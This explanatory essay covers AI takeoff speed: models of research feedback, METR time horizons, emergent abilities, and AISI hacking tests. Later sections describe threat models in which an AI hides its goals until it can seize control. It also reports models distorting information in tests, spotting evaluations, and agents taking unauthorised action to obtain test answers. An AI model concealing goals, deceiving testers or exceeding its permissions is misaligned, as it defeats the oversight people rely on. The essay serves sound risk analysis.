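In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

In this model, the rate at which an AI's ability grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI further. Good's argument covers only optimisation power. If an AI does all the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its ability, and the pattern of growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows by the same percentage every year, like money earning compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, ability grows by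 the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last.

The missing ingredient that Yudkowsky suspected would also affect the ratio. Bostrom imagined that programmers might lack one key insight for years while they got everything else ready. Once somebody found it, recalcitrance would drop steeply, and the system might go from below human level to far above it with hardly a pause. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but by "slow" he meant decades or centuries, and by "moderate" months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

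The ratio is hard to apply because nobody can measure recalcitrance. It has no unit, and people who disagree about it have no data to consult.

### When AI does the research

A later model replaces recalcitrance with a number that researchers can try to estimate, usually called *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much with it, such as run twice as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. If *r* is 0.5, the software doubles once for every two doublings of total research.

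Now suppose AI does all the research. For the software to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. From one doubling to the next, the time required therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which is 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

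| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 1 | Equally long | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

An r above 1 gives an intelligence explosion. With r = 2, the software is twice as good after one year, about 6 times as good after two years and 68 times as good after three. Four months later it is nearly 1,800 times as good. As with Christiano's shrinking doubling times, this looks like a jump, but the software passes through every level on the way. Taken literally, the formula makes the software infinitely good after 41 months. In reality the loop would hit a limit before then, because a chip can only do so much, however good its software is.

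Forethought, an organisation that studies how very capable AI might change the world, estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and at the top, only about three-fifths as long. Forethought also estimated about a 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had taken over the research.

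It also estimated that under fully automated research, software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If full automation arrived overnight, progress would suddenly speed up, though ability itself would not jump. If AI took over the work one kind of task at a time, progress would speed up over months or years instead. The estimate is based partly on guesses by five employees of AI companies, and critics worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence.

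Estimates of r depend on records of past research, which are scarce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares methods of estimating returns across several kinds of software, including chess programs, and notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. Researchers have only rough measures of research inputs and outputs, so the true uncertainty is larger than the ranges suggest.

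It isn't clear what produced past improvements in AI software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress might have come from better training data, rather than the new algorithms people often imagine, and that a handful of changes that help mainly in very large training runs might account for much of the rest. If so, many AI researchers working on a fixed set of computers would improve software less than the historical record implies. But Epoch AI also thinks that some analyses of a software explosion used overly conservative estimates, so correcting the estimates could make an explosion look more or less likely.

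Another objection implies that the model is too cautious. Its data all come from human researchers, and it treats an improvement in AI as if it only added more researchers of the same quality. A few months into an explosion, the AIs might have ideas that no number of human-level researchers would have had in that time, and r can't be estimated for such AIs from past data.

### Whether computing power would limit the loop

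The main objection to the model is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI programmers could write code for far more experiments than a company's computers could run.

Waiting for experiments could tightly limit how much AI speeds up research. If half the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments to finish, research could never go more than twice as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. If waiting took only a tenth of the time, the limit would be ten times as fast. Once the rest of the work took no time, hiring more AI researchers wouldn't help in either case.

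However, the waiting time could shrink. Researchers with unlimited time to think could choose better experiments and catch mistakes before running them. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large training runs. If the benefits of the most valuable changes appear only at full scale, as Epoch AI suspects was true of some past changes, a limited supply of chips will slow the loop much more.

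METR looked for such limits at Anthropic when it estimated that progress had doubled, the estimate behind the November forecasts for 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

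This is the closest outsiders have come to observing the loop directly, but the evidence is thin for such an important number. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it would help competitors.

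The model also assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Claude could fully automate AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The article also reports that researchers interviewed at OpenAI credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

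As long as people do an essential part of the work, they limit how fast the rest can go, so we can't yet infer r from how fast these companies are moving. A share that grows from 1 to 26 per cent in six months could soon come close to what the model assumes, but the remaining tasks could also prove to be the hard ones.

### How steady progress can look sudden

So far, "jump" has meant a sudden increase in ability itself. But people usually notice which tasks a system can complete, and that can change abruptly while the underlying skill improves steadily.

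Suppose a task, such as preparing a set of company accounts, has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The table adds a shorter and a longer task.

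| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Each row has a tenth as many errors per step as the row above. If engineers cut errors tenfold every two years, their progress would be steady. But an accountant who tried the system on the 50-step task would find it useless, then two years later find that it worked more often than not. Someone with a 500-step task would still find it useless at that point, and would be surprised by the same improvement two years later.

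Unlike in this example, real agents can notice a mistake and go back. An agent that recovers from most of its errors can finish a long task even if it makes many. Once agents learn to recover, success on long tasks may rise even faster than the table shows, because the ability to recover helps at every step.

Programmers seem to have experienced something like this at the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described it in January 2026 as a moment when incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems suddenly come within reach. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is what we would expect if reliability had been rising steadily.

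### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about the same effect a few years earlier under the name *emergent abilities*. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Anyone inclined to believe the awakening story could see that rise as a mind switching on.

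In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way the tests were scored. Testers had typically given a point only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. This rises to 33 per cent if it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, and to 77 per cent at 95 per cent per digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of steeply. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities listed for a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by using similarly strict scoring.

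Later work did not wholly support either side. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by their size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until prediction improved past a certain point, and then it began to rise, even when scores gave partial credit. Some thresholds are therefore due to the models themselves and not just to how their answers are scored. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability, and could anticipate some thresholds this way.

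Changing the scoring also doesn't remove the practical problem. A bank transfer won't reach the right account if only four of the five digits in the account number are correct, and a hacker who completes nine-tenths of a break-in may get nothing. When a task is all-or-nothing in practice, a sudden rise in the all-or-nothing score is a real change in what the system can do for its users. Partial scores do provide warning, however. A developer who had tracked the accuracy of each digit would have had good reason to expect correct answers soon, while one who tracked only complete answers would have seen only zeros.

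### Jumps in older technologies

Sudden jumps in AI would be less surprising if such jumps were common throughout the history of technology. AI Impacts searched for past jumps by extending earlier trends and calculating how many years of ordinary progress each new invention had delivered at once. In 38 trends, it found ten clear-cut jumps of at least a century's worth of progress.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a sudden jump. Explosives had been improving slowly for centuries. The first atomic bombs, which relied on newly discovered physics, released so much more energy for their weight that at the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken thousands of years. Other jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years before 1919, but none could fly the whole way across the Atlantic. When one did, the record for the crossing fell from days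 to hours, although aeroplanes had improved only a little since the year before.

Many of the jumps also mattered less than they appear to on a graph. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun sent shells some 40 kilometres into the air, several times higher than any human-made object had gone before, but it had little effect on the war. It is much easier to make one feature of a machine extreme than to make the machine far more useful overall. An AI that suddenly breaks the record on one benchmark may likewise not be much more useful overall.

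AI Impacts deliberately looked where it expected to find jumps, so ten in 38 isn't the rate at which technologies in general jump. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried a less selective count and got 24 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent. He pointed out that people had been working on AI for 60 years, that nothing in it resembled the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and that predicting a jump exactly around human level is more specific than predicting a jump somewhere. The 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet, which many people regard as the breakthrough that began the current era of AI, did not make AI Impacts' list.

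Past technologies therefore give Christiano's view some support, but jumps were too common among them to dismiss. They don't show whether intelligence is more like ships or explosives, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known trend for AI itself is in METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. A model with a two-hour time horizon has even odds of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

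The time horizon removes much of the distortion in all-or-nothing scores. In the earlier example, a system that is 90 per cent reliable per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps. At 99 per cent reliability that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent to 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer, so steady gains in reliability appear as steady growth in the horizon.

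On this measure, progress has accelerated without an obvious leap. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over METR's whole period of data, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the 210-day rate and 6.5-fold at the 135-day rate. Greenblatt had thought that much heavier use of reinforcement learning might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but it did not. He saw no very large jumps that year, although companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

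By November 2026 the trend had become harder to follow. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is finding out how long METR's tasks take people. No human tester succeeded at some of the tasks, so METR had to estimate those times.

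In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much such problems matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Claims about how fast models are improving are therefore better supported than claims that a model can do a day's work.

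ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If it did, those testers would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the tasks would look shorter than they are and the newest models' horizons would come out too low. In that case, progress has been faster than the chart suggests.

METR's trend is good evidence against the idea that AI barely improves until it suddenly wakes up. It covers several years and many models, each a little better than the last, and a model far above the line would stand out. But METR can only measure models it is able to test, so the trend doesn't rule out a jump in the next one. Good performance on software tasks with checkable results also may not carry over to other work.

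### What OpenAI's research figures add

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures success on real work instead of test questions. The company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from its staff without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, as The Rundown AI reported.

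Two measurements can't show whether a rise was smooth. The rate might have risen by about three percentage points a month, or it might have stayed at 23 per cent until a better model arrived in the summer and then doubled within a week. The tasks also changed over those months. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, in which case some of the improvement came from the researchers' choices. Or they may have given the agents harder tasks, in which case the figures understate how much the agents improved.

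An average over many kinds of work can also hide jumps. Suppose an agent always fails each of a hundred tasks until a certain day, then always completes it from then on. If those days are spread evenly over a year, the agent's average success rate rises in a nearly straight line, even though its success rate on each task jumped from 0 to 100 percent overnight.

OpenAI's tasks differ a great deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported for TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. A researcher who mostly checks training runs may feel that AI has taken over the job, while a colleague who writes complex code still does nearly everything by hand. This unevenness makes a single moment of human-level AI unlikely, at least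 for this generation of systems. It also makes the overall figure a poor guide to the abilities that would be dangerous, which might be well ahead of or well behind the average.

### The network that fell in every run

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported what looks like the clearest jump so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models have to break into and take over a simulated company network named Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

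Zero Energy was a serious test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the network with a security company, and that it was AISI's first without a deliberately planted way in. Some conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards and put no active defenders on the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer.

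However, the same two generations look quite different on tests with more than two possible results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of hacking problems:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
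| Irregular's real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular's real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular's real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular's real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra does much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on nearly every row, and going from 14 to 63 per cent in one generation is a big improvement. But only the AISI row looks like an ability suddenly switching on. GPT-5.6 Sol was already solving some of the hard problems, and GPT-6 Astra still couldn't solve any of the elite ones.

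Chance may have made the jump in that row look even sharper. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 76 per cent would succeed 11 times in a row about one time in 20. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made ten attempts with a true success rate of 25 per cent, it would have failed all ten about one time in 18. On a task of 50 steps, the success rate rises from 25 to 76 per cent when reliability per step rises from 97.3 to 99.5 per cent. The real improvement was probably larger than that, but it need not have been enormous.

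In an earlier AISI test in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended network that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Someone who had followed the average number of steps completed could have expected a model to finish the attack before long.

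AISI also tracks a time horizon for hacking, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos* described it as unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

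A one-time jump and a change of trend look the same at first, and only results from later models can distinguish them. After a one-time jump, later models would lie on a line higher than the old one but no steeper, whereas after a change of trend they would keep rising further above the old line. AISI has already had to revise its trend line once because it had underestimated the speed of progress. A tester who draws the earlier trend too low will mistake steady progress for a discontinuity.

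The Zero Energy results can't show whether the jump was sudden, because there is no earlier trend to compare them with. AISI reported one model that never succeeded and two that always did. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra over a long period, and unfinished versions might have broken into the network occasionally or got most of the way. Testing a series of these versions would show whether the ability arrived gradually during training, but only OpenAI has them.

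Pass-or-fail results also hide progress once a model has passed. Both Astra models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. An attack that takes about a third of the time and costs less than half as much is a considerable change for a company defending its network.

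## AI breaking free in one act compared with humans losing control by degrees

An AI that improves steadily can still go abruptly from never breaking into a network to always breaking in. Human control over AI could end just as abruptly. An AI whose goals people would oppose has a reason to behave well while they can stop it, but loses that reason once they can't. A catastrophe could therefore be sudden even if capability grows as gradually as Christiano expects. People could also lose control slowly, through decades of ordinary decisions, without any AI breaking free.

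### Good behaviour while weak

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, describes a future in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, people have good evidence that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they raise its intelligence. When they let it out, it turns on them.

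Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when an AI that has been cooperating begins to openly pursue the goals it already had. It cooperates while it is weak because people could otherwise switch it off or change its goals, and it turns once it is strong enough to expect to win. The safety record from before the turn is accurate, but it covers only machines that had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

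Suppose an AI values continued cooperation at 40, seizing control at 100, and a failed attempt at 0. It does better to try once its chance of success passes 40 per cent. If that chance starts at 5 per cent and rises by 5 percentage points a month, the AI cooperates for seven months and tries to seize control in the eighth. Its goals never changed, and its chance of success rose no faster in the eighth month than in the first, but anyone watching would think something had happened to it.

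The timing also depends on what the AI expects from cooperating. If its developers are about to change its goals, cooperating might be worth only 10, and it would try to take over with only a 15 per cent chance of success. It would probably fail, and the attempt would warn people. Bostrom's story is therefore most plausible if the AI can expect to win easily. Weaker AIs would presumably be bad at both hiding and attacking, so developers might see clumsy attempts first. But if they then train the model until it passes every test, they may have either removed the unwanted goal or taught the model to conceal it, and the test results could look the same.

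A treacherous turn doesn't always require earlier deception. Bostrom describes an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers, is pleasant company and earns money, until it becomes clever enough to work out that putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better. It may not have hidden anything before then, because it hadn't yet found this method.

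In *Terminator 2*, Skynet acquires its will when it wakes, so no earlier test could have found it. In what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, the AI has the dangerous goal all along. Researchers might detect that goal by studying the system's internal workings or by giving it an apparent opportunity to misbehave, although a capable system might recognise the trap. In the awakening story, a machine that has behaved well for years is harmless until it wakes, but in Bostrom's it may already be dangerous, because a machine hiding a dangerous goal would also behave well.

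### A slow failure that may end suddenly

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that AI failure would probably not follow the stereotype of a powerful, malicious machine taking its creators by surprise. He described a two-part alternative, the first part of which involves no attack.

Trial and error works best on things people can measure. A campaign can try thousands of messages on a voter called Bob and keep the ones that make him more likely to vote for Alice. It can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning lets organisations try far more strategies, so they will get much better at persuading Bob without getting equally good at helping him decide.

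The same thing could happen throughout society. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing complaints, and a company that uses it to raise profits might end up manipulating customers and regulators. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to follow, so they would hand that job to AI too, which would again pursue something measurable. Countries that stopped using AI this way would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile many people really would be getting richer, and intellectuals would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since the process would look much like corporate lobbying. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

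In the second part, training produces some AIs that seek influence, and they do well in training because that is a good way to gain it. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. He thought developers might get the goals roughly right before any AI was sophisticated enough to seek influence this way, because they modify AIs gradually. If developers failed, such AIs could end up running companies, police forces and armies, and they would behave well while people could still replace them.

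At some point society would depend on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures, in which the influence-seeking systems stopped cooperating. In Christiano's account, this treacherous turn involves many systems at once and doesn't require a single superintelligence to lead it. *What failure looks like* also includes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order, their automated forces ignore it, and they have no other forces to send.

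Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might be unable to reverse such a change if they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. Those employees could stop people from taking the work back, and people would have no other way to get it done.

However, institutions already cope with misleading measures. Auditors check accounts, journalists expose false crime figures, and voters remove governments. If AI strengthens these checks as much as it strengthens the organisations under scrutiny, the first part of Christiano's story fails. He expected people to push for reform but thought they would mostly aim at the wrong things. He also worried that if they dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them do more. He limited his claim to a takeoff slow enough for AI to spread through society. If takeoff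 were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without any AI seeking power. The argument was later published as a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference. It starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Culture has had limits too, because a society whose customs stopped people from working or raising children would not last long.

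If AI can replace people in these roles, those reasons weaken. A state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens. The changes also reinforce one another. Citizens with no economic power find it harder to influence the government, and a government that can use AI to shape culture can make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making every AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

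David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed everyday life under such a system on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argued that if citizens' only income were a payment from the state, they could get ahead only by persuading the state to give their group more, so many would become full-time activists.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures people's effective influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Humanity could score close to 0 while being numerous and prosperous. The paper treats the probability that people have lost their influence permanently as a separate quantity. If they could still take back the decisions they had handed over, the loss would be a bad period in history rather than permanent disempowerment.

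*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response from August 2025, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that they would lose control of the economy, because humans own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them heavily. The response considers it more likely that a small number of owners, executives and officials end up with nearly all the power. Their AI advisers could warn them truthfully if they were about to lose it. The response guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its designers intend is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But a concentration of power would also be a loss of control for the billions of people outside the small group in charge.

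Critics have also asked whether people could protect themselves with AI representatives that were completely loyal to them. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even loyal representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Suppose two rival countries each let human officials overrule their AI systems. If both keep this rule, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one drops it, that country becomes faster and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both drop it, each gets 2. Each government's loyal AI would correctly advise it to drop the rule whatever the other did, so both would get 2 instead of 3.

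The answer changes if the countries face the same choice repeatedly and each drops the rule for good once the other has done so. Over three rounds, a country that drops the rule first gets 4, then 2, then 2, for a total of 8, while two countries that keep it get 9 each. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on this kind of cooperation, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and AI could help them make agreements. Cooperation would be much harder among hundreds of companies that could secretly break the rule.

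The critical response also proposes leaving most of the work on this problem until later. A slow loss of control would give people time to study it with the help of powerful AI, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond. These priorities make sense if people can still act once they understand the problem. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because global emissions kept rising for decades after scientists explained the danger.

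### Small harms and a final trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also compares slow AI danger to climate change. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh calls the risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and *accumulative* if many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

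Her example, which doesn't require a superintelligence, is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

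The collapse would still look sudden. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, a major cyberattack has size 4, and accumulating harms reduce what the society can absorb by 0.5 a year. An attack in year 11 does only temporary damage. The same attack in year 13 brings the society down, because it can absorb only 3.5. The trigger could also be a deliberate takeover by a misaligned AI that had been waiting for its chance. A weakened society would be easier to take over, and the second part of Christiano's story ends in roughly this way.

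Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can travel, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. She proposes monitoring them for signs of danger, but does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI needs a wider range of mechanisms.

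Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that mostly looks on as things get worse. They include feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it. Such feedback has included English textile workers smashing machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacking threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers fighting for limits on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

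People would probably resist, but that might not be enough. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. Jedlička also thinks society might change abruptly before AI does. He uses *social singularity* to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived.

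### Four combinations

These accounts differ on whether capability rises suddenly and, separately, on whether people lose control suddenly. In the table, a "sudden" rise means either a jump above the earlier trend or growth too fast for institutions to respond to.

| | People lose control suddenly | People lose control gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises suddenly** | Yudkowsky's main forecast; the awakening story, which adds consciousness | Andrew Critch's "flash economy" |
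| **Capability rises gradually** | Bostrom's treacherous turn, as he tells it; the second part of Christiano's story; the end of Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario | The first part of Christiano's story; Kulveit and colleagues; Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario before the trigger |

The awakening story belongs in the top left cell. Skynet's ability grows without a jump, but 25 days is too short for any institution to react. Yudkowsky's forecast is in the same cell because it is equally abrupt. The other three cells all contain scenarios in which humans permanently lose control, though people who know only the film may assume that these cells describe milder dangers.

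The top right cell is the least familiar. In Critch's scenario, several AIs become superintelligent within months and make people rich. By the second year people depend on them completely and can no longer oppose them, and later the AIs use up resources that people need to live. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares this scenario with six others. It cites a survey in which leading researchers on AI safety and governance attributed about half of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI to three of the seven: a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent, and the two parts of Christiano's story.

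Some researchers are harder to place. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, an informal wiki table, lists Kokotajlo as expecting no jump in capability but thinking one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, which would put him in the bottom left cell. Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* explores several endings to a continuous but fast takeoff, in which people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants. The same growth curve can therefore lead to an outcome in either column, depending on the AIs' goals and how much people have put them in charge of.

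### What recent evidence supports

Researchers have seen models do several things a treacherous turn would require, though only in limited forms. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models from several developers sometimes withheld or distorted information in tests designed to reveal it. Extra training reduced such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better, so the real improvement was probably smaller. Developers would face the same uncertainty if a model were hiding a more dangerous goal.

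In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took serious unauthorised action to find the answers to a test. Unlike Bostrom's patient AI, they acted while people could still stop them, and they gained little by it. This supports the expectation that weaker systems will show warning signs, and shows that an AI can cause real harm without a long-term plan.

Oversight has become less reliable in at least one respect, because models now recognise tests more often. Developers can still look for bad intentions in the reasoning that models write down before they answer. In July 2025 a large group of researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that developers could lose this method by changing how they train or build models. That would make it harder to detect a treacherous turn and to check the everyday decisions people delegate to AI.

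Evidence for gradual disempowerment is harder to collect, because people can hand over decisions willingly and benefit from doing so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for small-scale signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, examining whether the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, replacing their values or leading them to act against those values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed the potential for severe harm of this kind, but that potential became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly.

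*Who's in Charge?* suggests how such effects could spread. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Those teams could win business by working faster, even if their results reflect human values less well. So far the conversations show only that some users are giving up their own judgement, not that economies or governments are escaping human control.

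## Experiments on whether the framing changes support for policy

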